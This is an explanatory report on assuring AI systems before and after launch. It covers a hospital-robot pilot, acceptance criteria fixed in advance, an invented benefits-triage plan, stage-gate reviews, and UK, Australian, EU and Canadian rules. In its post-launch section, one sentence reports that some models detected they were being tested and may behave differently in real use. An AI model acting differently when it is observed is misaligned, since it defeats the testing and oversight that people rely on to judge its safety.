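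Configuration and change management depend on each other, because a team can't tell whether anything has changed unless it has recorded which version it accepted. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the UK public sector, warns that teams can't reproduce problems or audit changes without version control.

### The hospital robot

MITRE piloted the process on five systems: a policy search tool, a system that recommends courses of action, an augmented reality microscope, a biometric system and a healthcare robot. Robbins and colleagues give the most detail on the robot, a prototype that takes a task from a clinician, drives to the patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

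The team wrote the management components first and described the system while building it. Some of the team's assurance goals had little to do with safety in the usual sense. Patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so the team counted wasting their time as a failure.

Two hazards stood out. If the robot mistook one patient for another, it could enter readings in the wrong record, and a clinician might then give the wrong treatment. The robot could also get lost. The team expected this to happen often and to do harm mostly by delaying care. Testing supported both judgements, so the team changed the design. It rebuilt the software so that the robot would confuse patients only after a series of unlikely, independent failures. It also added a separate positioning system, a kind of indoor GPS, to check the robot's estimate of its location.

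How well the checks protect against mix-ups depends on how independent they are. If three checks each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together about once in a million times. But if all three rely on the same out-of-date list of beds, one wrong entry can make them all fail.

The team then repeated the process and found 58 risks relevant to the completed system. The parts it had added could fail in new ways, but the team had designed the system to contain those failures without harm. It tested the system offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, and concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, though some components still needed improvement. Robbins and colleagues don't report how many risks they found in the first round, so we can't tell how many the redesign added.

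The pilot illustrates why to start a plan early, since the team could still change the architecture. It is weaker as evidence that plans make systems safer, because MITRE devised the process, developed the robot and judged the outcome, and it published no error rates from before and after the redesign. The team also only drafted the protocols for upkeep. Its change management plan, for example, required people to review each change and run automatic tests before it took effect. The team never put that plan into practice, so the pilot doesn't show whether a hospital's technicians would follow it when they are busy.

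The pilots also showed that a team can stop after the first step, which helps if its budget is small, and still have a report on the system's main assurance needs. That report may be enough for the team to change the design or drop the idea.

### From risks to claims

Ariel Kapusta worked on both the MITRE process and the later US defence framework, and the two share many parts. The main difference is that the defence framework starts from what must be true of the system, set out as a broad claim and smaller sub-claims, as described earlier for the scribe.

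For the hospital robot, the sub-claims might be that it reaches the right patient, that its readings agree with a nurse's, that it enters them in the right record, and that staff notice when it gets lost. A tester can check each of these separately. But all four could be true and the broad claim still false, for example if the robot blocks a corridor during an emergency. The reviewer of an assurance case therefore has to examine how the developers split the claim, as well as the evidence for each part.

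Kapusta and colleagues place this work in a phase called "prepare for assurance", which has eight steps. Developers open the plan, describe the need, document the system and identify what is specific to AI about it, such as its data and its interactions with people. They then define the claims and decide what types of evidence each claim needs, how to validate it, and how people will review and accept the finished case. They fill in the activities, roles, schedules and resources only after making these decisions. Finally, they write the protocols for a later phase, "maintain assurance", which covers the system in operation.

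In the "establish assurance" phase, developers plan an assessment, carry it out, analyse the results, improve the system and check that the improvements worked. An assessment can be a test, survey, inspection or simulation. The developers then submit the assurance case for review. They repeat these steps until those with the authority to accept the top-level case do so, which ends the phase.

The framework leaves both roles and thresholds to developers and their organisations. Congress has since pushed for more uniformity. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Secretary of Defense to assess all major AI systems with one standard framework (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*).

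### Why the criteria come before the results

A team that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can always pass, even if everyone is honest. If an AI scribe names the wrong drug in 1.4% of notes, a limit of 1.5% starts to look reasonable, especially to people who have spent a year on the project and have a launch date. The team can usually also defend several ways of measuring the same thing. It could count errors per note or per drug, or leave out recordings with poor sound, and one of these choices will probably give a better figure than the others.

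Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team tests it ten times, each time with a new sample and no real improvement to the system, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Kapusta and colleagues have developers repeat the "establish" phase until they obtain acceptance, so a plan needs a limit on attempts, or a stricter standard for later ones. It also needs fresh data for the test that decides acceptance. JSP 936 requires projects to keep training, test and verification data separate, and a separate team to check the model's performance on the verification data.

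This rule applies to the tests on which acceptance will depend, so a team can still explore. Kapusta and colleagues point out that early assessments are often a way to discover hazards. A team can't sensibly set a pass mark for a hazard it hasn't yet identified.

Teams building other kinds of software already work this way. Under NASA's software handbook, teams define acceptance criteria in the formulation phase, early in a project, and plan how they will make a decision from the test results. Under the UK public sector testing framework, teams also document target values during planning, as the benchmark for later tests.

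The two American plans are less strict about timing than they appear. Robbins and colleagues put testable requirements in the first step, but the verification and validation protocol, which documents the tests, is an output of the last step. A team that followed this literally would write up its test methods after using them. Kapusta and colleagues settle the evidence requirements earlier, in the "prepare" phase, but list an approved plan only among the outputs of the "establish" phase. A team could follow every step without anyone outside it agreeing to the criteria before the results came in. The simplest fix is for the approver to sign the criteria before the deciding test begins.

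Early criteria can turn out to be wrong. For example, the team may learn that doctors care far more about missed allergies than about misspelt drug names. The plan should therefore allow for changes. The UK Ministry of Defence's planning objectives include a means of agreeing changes, deviations and waivers to approved plans. If the team changes a criterion after seeing results, it should test against the new criterion with new data.

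### An invented plan for benefit claims

The example in this section is invented, but the public guidance it uses is real. A benefits department wants a model that flags some new claims for staff to check by hand before payment. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), puts benefits triage in the third of its four risk tiers. The default requirements for that tier include at least 92% accuracy on a test set and an accuracy gap of no more than five percentage points between protected groups. Departments may set stricter requirements, but they need a board's approval to set more lenient ones.

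If the team copied both numbers into its plan, a useless model could meet the criteria. Suppose 4% of claims contain an error. A model that never flags anything is right about the other 96%, well above the minimum. If errors are equally common in every group, its accuracy gap between groups is zero.

The five-point limit can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the model wrongly flags 4% of correct claims from non-disabled people and 9% of correct claims from disabled people, and catches real errors equally well in both groups. Accuracy then differs by 4.8 points (0.96 × 5), just within the limit. Yet a disabled person who fills in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to wait while somebody checks it. The team therefore writes its own assurance claim.

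| Entry | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model flags correct claims from disabled people at most two percentage points more often than correct claims from others |
| Measure | The share of correct claims flagged among disabled people, minus the share among everyone else |
| Threshold | The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below two points |
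| Evidence | 4,000 correct claims from each group, drawn at random and checked in full by staff who can't see the flags; none of them used in training |
| Owner | The head of data science, by name |
| Approver | The senior responsible owner, by name, who may not approve over the assurance board's written objection |

Without the random sample, the department would know the truth mainly about claims that had already looked suspicious. The threshold determines the sample size. If the model wrongly flags about 8% of correct claims, 4,000 from each group give a margin of error of about one point, so the model will pass if the observed gap is no more than about one point. With 500 from each group, the margin would be almost three points, and the model would fail even if the test found no gap.

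Staff will have to check about 8,300 claims to find 8,000 correct ones. At half an hour each, the checks would take one person more than two years. If the plan's resources entry allows only a fortnight for testing, a reader can tell in advance that the team will not produce the evidence.

The claim about disabled people isn't enough, because a model that flags nothing would meet it. The plan needs another claim, perhaps that the model flags at least 60% of claims containing an error. The same checks would find about 330 such claims to test this on. The plan also needs a claim about staff capacity, since a model that flags more claims than staff can check will delay payments however accurate it is.

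In the invented plan, the approver's entry gives the department's assurance board a veto over the decision to go live. CDDO is unclear about who has this authority. In its description of the governance tiers, the board approves the decision, but in its chart of responsibilities, the senior responsible owner is accountable for it and the board is only among those to consult. The difference would matter only if the board and the owner disagreed.

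### Accepting the assurance case

When the evidence is ready, the head of data science puts it into an assurance case, and someone must decide whether to accept it. Designing Buildings' *Acceptance criteria* reproduces a helpful definition from the building services body BSRIA, which describes acceptance as "a formal action, taken by a person with appropriate authority". That person declares that some part of the project meets its requirements, so the next activities can proceed.

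Review and acceptance are different judgements. A reviewer in the benefits department looks for faults in the argument, such as a sample that leaves out people who apply by telephone. The senior responsible owner decides whether the department can accept the remaining risk, including that the model will still wrongly flag some disabled claimants. A good review can find that the argument is sound but the risk is still too high.

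The record of the decision should include the accepted risks as well as the signatures. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, has the business owner and other key stakeholders sign to confirm that the system has met all its criteria and to acknowledge any risks or limitations they have accepted. Without that acknowledgement, a signatory could later say they had approved the system without knowing about a risk or limitation.

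It is less clear whose acceptance should count. Kapusta and colleagues say only that the "relevant stakeholders" must accept the case. Robbins and colleagues concede that some stakeholders may want more assurance than the process has achieved and refuse to accept the remaining risk. In the benefits example, claimants have the most to lose, but they don't sign anything. The department could ask a disability organisation to comment on the two-point limit before testing, but it would have to write that into the plan, because neither process requires it.

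A plan should also allow the approver to reject the system. Kapusta and colleagues describe no step at which developers give up, only further rounds of improvement. CDDO has assessors ask teams at the pilot stage what would cause them to stop or redesign the system. The plan should record the answer so that the approver can refer to it if the system repeatedly fails its tests and the supplier asks for another round.

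### How project managers plan assurance

Much of this is familiar to people who run large projects of any kind. The Association for Project Management's *Guide to Integrated Assurance Management* (2025) describes a similar document, the "integrated assurance management approach", which a project's sponsor approves. In it, project leaders summarise the project's purpose and risks, say who has authority over what, explain how they will work with partners, and estimate what the assurance will cost. A separate plan covers the individual assurance activities.

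The guide divides assurance into three levels, and project leaders write down what each will provide and when. In the benefits department, the data science team's own tests would be at the first level, checks by the risk and compliance unit at the second, and internal audit at the third. InfoGovANZ's template has a similar arrangement, with internal audit for systems of elevated risk. All three levels can exist inside one organisation, so third-level assurance does not necessarily come from a third party.

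Writing the levels side by side helps expose gaps between them. In the guide's invented example, two aerospace companies are developing a product together. Each company's auditors have looked only at that company's finances, while quality teams concentrate on testing technical components. The programme manager learns late that a subcontractor is still upgrading features it had apparently delivered. Kapusta and colleagues describe an equivalent problem with AI. Security testers look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both groups approve the robot, but neither considers whether somebody could tamper with its sensor readings to make it move dangerously. If the plan contained a claim that the robot moves safely under attack, somebody would have to find evidence for it.

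MITRE's thirteen components don't include a check on the assurance itself. The Association for Project Management adds one by having leaders set out in advance when and how they will evaluate their assurance approach. After a year, for example, the benefits department might check which reviews had changed a decision and drop the rest.

However, the association's document lasts only until the project closes and the operational business takes over, which suits AI badly. For a bridge or an office move, most of the uncertainty may be over by then. A benefits model will keep receiving new kinds of claim long after its project team has disbanded, so an AI plan has to continue and its next owner has to accept it. An AI team would also need to add entries for model versions and training data, which the project guide's outline lacks.

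### Keeping the plan from becoming paperwork

A sceptical project manager could reasonably object that all of this produces documents instead of better systems. Even in MITRE's own pilot, the upkeep protocols were never put into practice. The UK's Defence AI Centre seems to share the worry. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, its practitioners' handbook presents assurance as a recurring cycle rather than a one-off "tick-box" exercise, with short "model cards" and "system cards" that teams keep up to date. But teams can neglect these cards as easily as any other document.

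CDDO offers a four-point scale for the answers teams give to assessors, which helps identify answers that are only paperwork. "We have tested this" earns one point. To earn four, a team has to say what the testing showed, which control deals with the problem, who owns that control and when the team will revise it. Most of the weak entries for the scribe would earn one point on this scale.

Three features make a plan enforceable, and the first is a named approver with the power to refuse. In the benefits department, the senior responsible owner has that power only if the engineers can't run the model on live claims until she has signed. "The board" is a poor entry for an approver, because each member can later avoid responsibility by claiming to have had doubts.

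**Testable criteria** give her grounds to refuse. They are easiest to write for accuracy, but *RAI Acceptance Testing*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies them to ethical principles too. The team turns each principle into a requirement with its own acceptance test, and records who dealt with any problem and how. The limit on wrongly flagging disabled people is a criterion of this kind.

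Some important concerns can't be measured. In one of MITRE's pilots, some problems arose because the designers made poor use of specialist knowledge about the task, and Robbins and colleagues warn that such concerns may not correspond to any metric. If a plan allows only numerical measures, the team will leave these concerns out. The team can instead name an expert in the plan, such as an experienced benefits officer, to give a written judgement with reasons that a reviewer can challenge.

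**Version control** applies to the plan as well as the model. JSP 936 recommends but does not require version-controlled planning documents. CDDO has a "hard rule" against silent updates to a model and requires teams to set their thresholds before launch. However, a team could meet that deadline by finishing its tests and then choosing a threshold that the model had already met. A dated history of the plan lets an auditor check whether the team set the threshold before it saw the results.

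The effort should depend on the stakes. Few organisations would have the resources for 8,300 manual checks on a tool that searches internal documents. For its lowest tier, CDDO expects little more than basic evaluation, usage logs and light checks on privacy and security. InfoGovANZ allows for organisations with no data scientists, where records or IT staff may do the testing with outside help. For such a team, a two-page plan with one named approver and three criteria that the system could fail would be more useful than thirteen components filled in from a template.

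## Which reviews take place before an AI system goes live?

The usual way to review a system before launch is the stage gate, a review between two project stages that ends in a decision on whether the next stage may begin. The project team brings evidence, and a reviewer questions the team about it and writes up the findings. A decision-maker then lets the project proceed, with or without conditions, or stops it.

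The reviewer and the decision-maker should be different people. The decision-maker has to weigh any faults in the evidence against the money already spent and the launch date a minister has announced, so a decision-maker who also reviewed the evidence would have a reason not to look hard for faults.

### Gates in government projects

The UK government has reviewed its large projects at set points, called gates, since the early 2000s. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) now arranges independent reviews of the most complex and risky projects, and the Treasury often requires a review before it gives formal approval. NISTA's *Gate 2 Review* (2026) describes the second of the five standard gates. Reviewers examine the delivery strategy before the business case goes to the project board, to help the board decide whether the project is ready to go to market.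 The timing matters because stopping a project after inviting bids damages the government's reputation.

Review reports are mainly about risk. NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report* bases a project's overall rating on how severe and urgent its risks are. Supply Ontario instead adds up points, so a vendor could make up for a zero on accuracy with points on other criteria.

A gate review is a snapshot and does not replace a full audit opinion on risk management and control, according to the UK government's *Gate review 5 operational review and benefits realisation*.

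Some reviews can't delay a project. Western Australia has a board of independent technical and ethical experts who advise on public sector AI projects, but the WA Government tells agencies that the advice is non-binding and that they can continue a project while the board considers it. The advice may still be useful to a team, but the board may find a serious fault after people have started using the system.

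Letting a project proceed on conditions makes sense when the fault is small and the team knows how to fix it, but it is also an easy way to avoid an argument. If the condition for an AI scribe is to "improve testing on accents", nobody can say that the team has failed to meet it. A better condition would require the team to test 300 notes from patients with Caribbean accents by 1 June, and to delay the launch if the results are late.

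### From first idea to launch

The team has little evidence at the early gates, when it can still change almost everything. By the time it has plenty of evidence, at the late gates, few changes are easy to make. A reviewer therefore has to look for different things as the project goes on.

At the planning gate, the team can still decide not to use AI. It may have only a description of the problem, a prototype and a first list of risks. CDDO also expects a comparison with a manual process or a system of fixed rules, and a reviewer should not approve a proposal without one. For example, a clinic that wants an AI scribe to reduce its doctors' evening typing might do as well with dictation software, but it is unlikely to find this out after signing a three-year contract. The reviewer should also send back a proposal in which nobody is responsible for the risk.

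By the design and data gate, the team has settled the system's purpose but can still easily change the requirements, pass marks and choice of data. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* lists evidence that should exist by then, such as the share of records with missing values, the balance between groups, and a count of examples for each situation the system will encounter. A reviewer can learn more from that count than from the size of the dataset, because a scribe vendor might have 50,000 recordings and none with an interpreter in the room. The reviewer should reject pass marks that no system could fail, and data that leave out people the system will affect.

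If the organisation is buying the system, this is probably the last review before it signs the contract. The reviewer should check that the contract lets the buyer run its own tests and requires the vendor to announce updates, because the vendor can charge for both once the buyer has signed.

At the development gate, the team has a candidate model that it can still retrain, replace or give new instructions, though collecting new data would now take months. The main evidence is the model's performance on data that the developers kept out of its training. The UK testing framework gives the example of a model that is 99% accurate on its training data but 85% accurate on other data, which suggests that it has memorised its training examples. A reviewer should refuse a candidate if nobody has recorded exactly which version it is, or if the developers have already tried it on the final test data.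 Buyers of a finished product seldom see this evidence and have to ask the vendor for it.

After testing, a redesign is expensive, but the team can still narrow the use. If an AI scribe works in quiet family practices but fails in emergency departments, the team can release it only to the family practices. In the UK testing framework, the test report normally ends in one of three recommendations: deploy, deploy with a few conditions, or rework. The reviewer needs a result for every criterion in the plan, a list of unresolved faults and the findings from trials with users. A reviewer should refuse a report that uses a good average to make up for a failed criterion.

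The decision to deploy depends partly on whether the organisation can run the system and manage without it. Under the UK testing framework, a team first carries out an operational acceptance test to check whether staff can overrule the system, how long they take to shut it down, and whether people can take the work back. CDDO has assessors ask "Who can pause, disable or roll back the AI component?" and expects a log of a rehearsal. A rehearsal reveals problems that are easy to miss in a written procedure, such as a clinic having lost its only typist. A reviewer should not pass a system if nobody has tried the rollback or if the launch version differs from the one tested.

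At this point, teams can easily change only how many people the system affects at first. CDDO builds its whole sequence of gates around this number. A pilot leads to a "managed beta" with limited users, then to a beta with real users, and then to live operation. Teams must not treat good results in a pilot as proof that the system is ready for the whole public. Even at the last gate, the decision-maker can choose a limited launch, a delay or a reassessment.

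### What to ask: the Home Office question bank

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a bank of questions for teams that must show evidence of assurance. CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire (v4.3)* presents the redrafted version, with 146 questions. It classifies each question by governance stage (ten in all), lifecycle stage (five), risk tier (three) and ethical dimension (15). Every team answers 47 questions. Teams with high-risk or business-critical systems answer another 95, and teams using generative AI another four. The benefits model is high-risk but not generative, so its team would answer 142 questions, about three times as many as a team with a simple tool for sorting office mail.

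Most of the "governance stages" are really topics, such as security and privacy (eight questions) or human oversight (seven). The largest is use-case and impact assessment, with 39 questions. The lifecycle stages determine when a team has to answer the questions.

| Lifecycle stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | 87 |
| Development | 20 |
| Testing | 17 |
| Deployment | 11 |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 11 |

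Three-fifths of the questions come up in planning and design. CDDO considers this normal for an upfront framework, and it raises the questions when changes are cheapest. But many of the answers at that stage can only be intentions. A benefits team can promise during planning that staff will check every flagged claim within a week, but it can't show this until staff are doing the work. Only 28 questions belong to testing and deployment, so reviewers at those stages should also check whether the intentions stated in planning were carried out.

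There are 25 questions on legal and regulatory compliance and eight on bias and fairness. The number of questions is a poor guide to the effort each subject needs, because answering a single question about unequal treatment could take the benefits team's 8,300 manual checks.

CDDO's operating model, which draws partly on the bank, has its own sample questions for assessors. They include "What non-AI options did you consider?" for a pilot, "What happens when the AI output is wrong?" for the managed beta, and "How are model updates approved?" before live operation. None of these can be answered with a yes or no. If the benefits team answers the second question by saying that staff will correct the error, the assessor can ask how long the claimant goes without money in the meantime.

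The bank is not settled government policy. According to CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, the website that hosts the bank is an alpha version, is not an official GOV.UK page, and may change.

### When to ask: Australia's federal policy

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) sets binding rules on timing for Australia's federal government. Its second version took effect on 15 December 2025. According to the agency's *Implementation* (2025), the policy applies to federal departments and most other agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, but defence and the intelligence services are exempt.

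Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency with a new use for AI must check during the design phase, while it is still developing the requirements, whether the policy covers that use, and document the answer. If it does, the agency starts an impact assessment in the same phase. It must finish the assessment and apply any agreed measures to reduce the risks before it deploys the system.

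The assessment produces an inherent risk rating, meaning the risk before controls. If that rating is high, the agency must report the use to its accountable official, with the reasons, the proposed controls and the risk that would remain. A board or senior executive must also oversee the use. An Australian team can't avoid this extra oversight by promising a control, whereas under JSP 936 a promised control can lower the level of approval. If the rating is medium, the agency only has to consider whether oversight by a board or executive would help.

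The agency itself decides whether to deploy, and the Digital Transformation Agency learns of a high-risk use after that decision. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool* tells agencies not to treat it "as authorising proposed AI use". The requirements for high-risk uses establish that somebody senior has seen the risks, but they do not include a reviewer from outside the agency who could give an independent opinion on whether the assessment is right.

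Agencies must reassess a system whenever its scope, use or operation changes materially, and they must review high-risk uses at least every 12 months after launch. They had a year from the policy's start, until 15 December 2026, to begin assessing new uses, and they have until 30 April 2027 to assess existing ones. An agency could therefore have launched a system in mid-2026 without an assessment, as long as it completes one by the April deadline.

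The Digital Transformation Agency says it piloted the tool with volunteer agencies in late 2024 as the "Pilot AI assurance framework", then renamed it to reflect its scope better. The new name is more accurate, because an impact assessment identifies what could go wrong and how an agency will respond, but someone still has to test whether the response works. Technical teams can use the Digital Transformation Agency's 102-page *Australian Government AI technical standard* for that testing. The standard is listed among the resources to "also consider", so the deadlines come from the policy.

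### Who assesses: the EU's conformity assessment

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to put it through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market. Some systems need a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a member state, but most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act do not.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Date of application |
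|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying faces at a distance | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment, exam marking and eligibility for benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

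Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the Act. A biometrics provider that has applied them can choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body. It must use a notified body if it hasn't applied them, or for any part of a standard that the EU has published with a restriction. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body.

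The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for the listed uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products by a year. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. They also moved machinery out of this part of the Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

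For other products, adding AI does not by itself require a review by a notified body. For example, if the law on toys lets a manufacturer assess its own product when it follows harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so for a toy that contains high-risk AI. But it must also have applied standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

Under European Union rules, a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. The full rules then apply. A recruitment software company therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027, and afterwards to leave known weaknesses unfixed if fixing them would require a significant redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't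 changed.

If an agency in an EU country built the benefits model, it would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system and would carry out its own assessment. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled heart monitor would often need an outside assessor. Both systems can do serious harm, but a network of outside assessors already existed under product safety law and not in welfare administration.

### Outside experts before launch: Canada's peer review

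Canada involves outsiders in the kind of decision that the EU leaves to self-assessment. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The government last amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The department answers a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high). Systems at level 2 or above need a peer review.

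Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department must consult at least one expert for systems at impact levels 2 and 3. The expert may be an academic, a researcher from a civil society group, a contractor or an official from another public body. Level 4 requires at least two experts and two independent reports. Reviewers first check the department's answers to the questionnaire. If they find discrepancies that call for a new questionnaire, they should go no further until the department has dealt with them. This order is sensible because a system at the wrong impact level would face the wrong requirements everywhere else.

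Reviewers then examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the model and the department's readiness to operate the system. They don't have to reproduce the department's results, so a reviewer could approve a sound testing method without noticing a mistake in how it was carried out.

The Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months for the expert review, and holding it late enough for the experts to see the system that will go live. The department also needs enough time before launch to fix the problems they find. The final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones, and records which version of the model the experts reviewed.

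The department writes a response, and both documents go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme before launch. She can go ahead against the experts' advice, because the department may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. But it must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. A claimant's lawyer or a journalist can then see what the experts warned about. Because the experts can't block the launch, much of the review's influence depends on publication, and a department that publishes only a summary keeps some control over what outsiders learn.

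### A calendar for the benefits model

The benefits department can combine these approaches. In the hypothetical calendar below, its risk and compliance unit reviews the evidence at each gate, and the senior responsible owner decides whether the project proceeds. Outside experts join the review before the last gate.

| Week | Event | What must be ready | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Planning gate | The share of claims with errors; a comparison with fixed rules and random checks; a risk tier | Nobody has said what would make the department stop |
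| 12 | Design and data gate | Signed pass marks, including the two-point limit; comments from a disability organisation; a sampling plan | No staff available for the 8,300 checks |
| 13–24 | Manual checks | Ten trained staff who can't see the model's flags | – |
| 18 | Booking of outside experts | A description of the system and a draft contract | – |
| 26 | Development gate | One recorded version that beats fixed rules on data kept out of training | The developers have seen results from the manual checks |
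| 30 | Testing gate | Results for every pass mark | A missed pass mark, or one that changed after the results |
| 31–38 | Outside review | The test report, the data and access to the model | – |
| 40 | Decision to deploy | The experts' report, the department's published response and a rehearsed shutdown | A written objection from the assurance board |

The manual checks take 4,150 hours, or about 12 weeks for ten people working 35 hours a week. They don't depend on the model, because staff establish which claims contain errors regardless of its output. The department can therefore run the checks while the developers are still working on the model, and save three months. But it has to keep the results from the developers, or the sample will no longer be a fair test.

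The outside experts need as much notice. For UK government reviews, NISTA's *Programme Team and SRO Briefing Note* (2026) schedules the first meeting with the project team 12 to 14 weeks before the review. It also requires a new risk assessment for each review, because the level of risk can change during the project. The benefits team should also reassess the risk before each gate. If the department decides in week 20 to use the model on housing claims as well, the tier set in week 4 may no longer be right.

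The schedule leaves no time to repeat a failed test. If the model misses the two-point limit in week 30, the team needs a new version and a new sample, which means another 12 weeks of checks. A department that has promised ministers a launch in week 41 will be tempted to reuse the old sample or relax the limit to three points. It would do better to announce the launch date after the testing gate.

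### Gates and continuous release

Many software teams would object that gates belong to projects with an end, such as a bridge or a new tax form. An AI team may release a new version every week. CDDO likewise says in its risk management toolkit that for AI "there is no 'final version' to validate against". An eight-week outside review can't be completed before each weekly release. If the department insisted on one, the team would save up its changes for two or three large releases a year, and would then have trouble telling which change had caused a problem.

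The usual advice is to match the depth of a review to the risk. Under CDDO's operating model, a change to the prompt (the written instructions to a model) in a tool at the lowest of the four risk tiers needs only a colleague's review and a log entry. For a system in the third tier, like the benefits model, the same change goes before a change advisory board. Teams using certain pre-approved designs in the two lowest tiers don't need individual review by a board. The UK testing framework encourages teams to automate checks so they run with every release.

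For a new version of a third-tier model, CDDO prescribes a "canary" release, in which the new version handles 5% of cases, then 25%, then all of them, and staff can switch it off at any point. This detects large faults well. If the benefits department receives 10,000 claims a week, the new version handles 500 at first, of which about 480 are correct. If it wrongly flags 12% of correct claims when the old version flagged 8%, staff will find about 58 wrongly flagged claims instead of 38, an increase that would rarely happen by chance.

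Trying the new version on 5% of claims for a week is a poor way to detect the unequal treatment that the plan is meant to prevent. If a fifth of claimants are disabled, the measured difference between disabled and other claimants would have a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points, and the plan's limit for that difference is two. The department would need about six months at 5% of claims to match the precision of the original test. If the new version handled every claim, one week would almost be enough, but every claimant would then be part of the experiment.

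The reply answers most of the objection if someone can tell in advance which changes are risky. This is harder with AI than with ordinary software because changing a few words in a prompt can alter thousands of outputs. Automated tests on every release help because they can reveal that a supposedly minor change wasn't minor. For changes that could affect how the model treats different groups, the benefits team would still need a new sample and a full test.

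The objection is also weak before the first launch. Even a team that releases every week signs the main contract and first exposes the public to the system only once, and both steps are hard to undo. For systems older than Canada's directive, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats an existing system as new if a change in its scope or functionality could affect the decision. This test can also help decide which updates should be reviewed like a first launch. Moving the benefits model to a faster server would not meet the test, but lowering its threshold for flagging claims would, even if that meant changing only one number.

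## What keeps assurance valid after an AI system goes live?

An accepted assurance case covers only the version, users and setting it describes, so Kapusta and colleagues make assurance after launch depend on three conditions: the system still operates within its scope, it remains effective, and its risks remain acceptable. Any of these conditions can fail later, even if the reviewers before launch made no mistakes.

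Assurance can stop being valid after launch for four common reasons. The inputs can shift, as when a benefits department redesigns its claim form and people start describing their income differently. A supplier can replace the model inside a product. Users can find new uses for a system, as when a doctor who bought an AI scribe for notes starts using it to draft referral letters. Rules can change, so that a model trained on last year's income limit flags people who are now entitled to the money. Only the supplier's replacement alters the software, so a team that retests only after software updates will miss the other three changes.

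Tests done before launch may not predict how an AI system behaves, even on its first day in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on 87 papers and three workshops, notes that most of these tests take place in controlled conditions and that a model may respond differently to the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

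### Monitoring, scheduled reviews and triggered reviews

| Activity | What it can catch in the benefits model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of chosen measures | A jump in the number of flags after the form changes | Anything nobody chose to measure, such as claimants who give up while waiting |
| Periodic review of the whole assurance case | New laws, and uses that have crept in | Harm that starts a week after the review |
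| Triggered review after an event or a breached threshold | A supplier's announced update, or a serious complaint | Events nobody reports, and thresholds nobody set |

Even careful monitoring can miss a slow decline. If the share of correct flags falls by half a percentage point a month, no single month's drop looks alarming, but after two years the share has fallen by 12 points. To catch this, the team has to compare current figures with those from launch.

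Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as one of the field's unsettled questions. CDDO expects a quarterly re-certification record for systems in its two highest risk tiers, while Australia's federal policy allows up to 12 months between reviews of high-risk uses. If a supplier releases a new model every six weeks, the product could change twice between quarterly reviews, so a team also needs triggers for unscheduled reviews.

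### The "maintain" phase

The "maintain assurance" phase of Kapusta and colleagues' framework has ten activities, which don't form a sequence. Some run all the time, while others are done at intervals or after an event. The assurance plan has to specify when each one is done.

For the drone system that identifies military vehicles, monitoring would cover its error rate, the condition of its cameras and signs that the terrain no longer resembles the training images. The team separately collects information that sensors don't provide, such as new regulations, maintenance records and an analyst's remark that she ignores the system when it snows. Someone then has to review all this "with some frequency", and the plan should specify who and when. Otherwise, the analyst's remark may go unread for months.

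The team needs a procedure for requesting and reviewing every change, including any retraining of the model. It also has to verify which software version each drone is running, because test results for the current version may not apply to a drone that missed an update. Other activities include telling stakeholders about changes and incidents, dealing with new risks, and keeping the plan up to date.

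Kapusta and colleagues require reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system, and after someone identifies a possible risk that nobody had anticipated. They leave the definition of "major" to the plan. A team that makes 20 minor changes a year might never make one that counts as major, so it should compare each new version with the version the risk owner accepted, as well as with the previous one. A newly suspected risk requires reassessment even if it has not yet caused harm. For example, if another unit reports that a certain camouflage net fools a similar model, the drone team should test its own model against that net.

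The duties listed for this phase are sound, but Kapusta and colleagues describe them only at a high level and report no experience of carrying them out. MITRE likewise reports no experience of using its robot's upkeep protocols.

### Reviews after an incident

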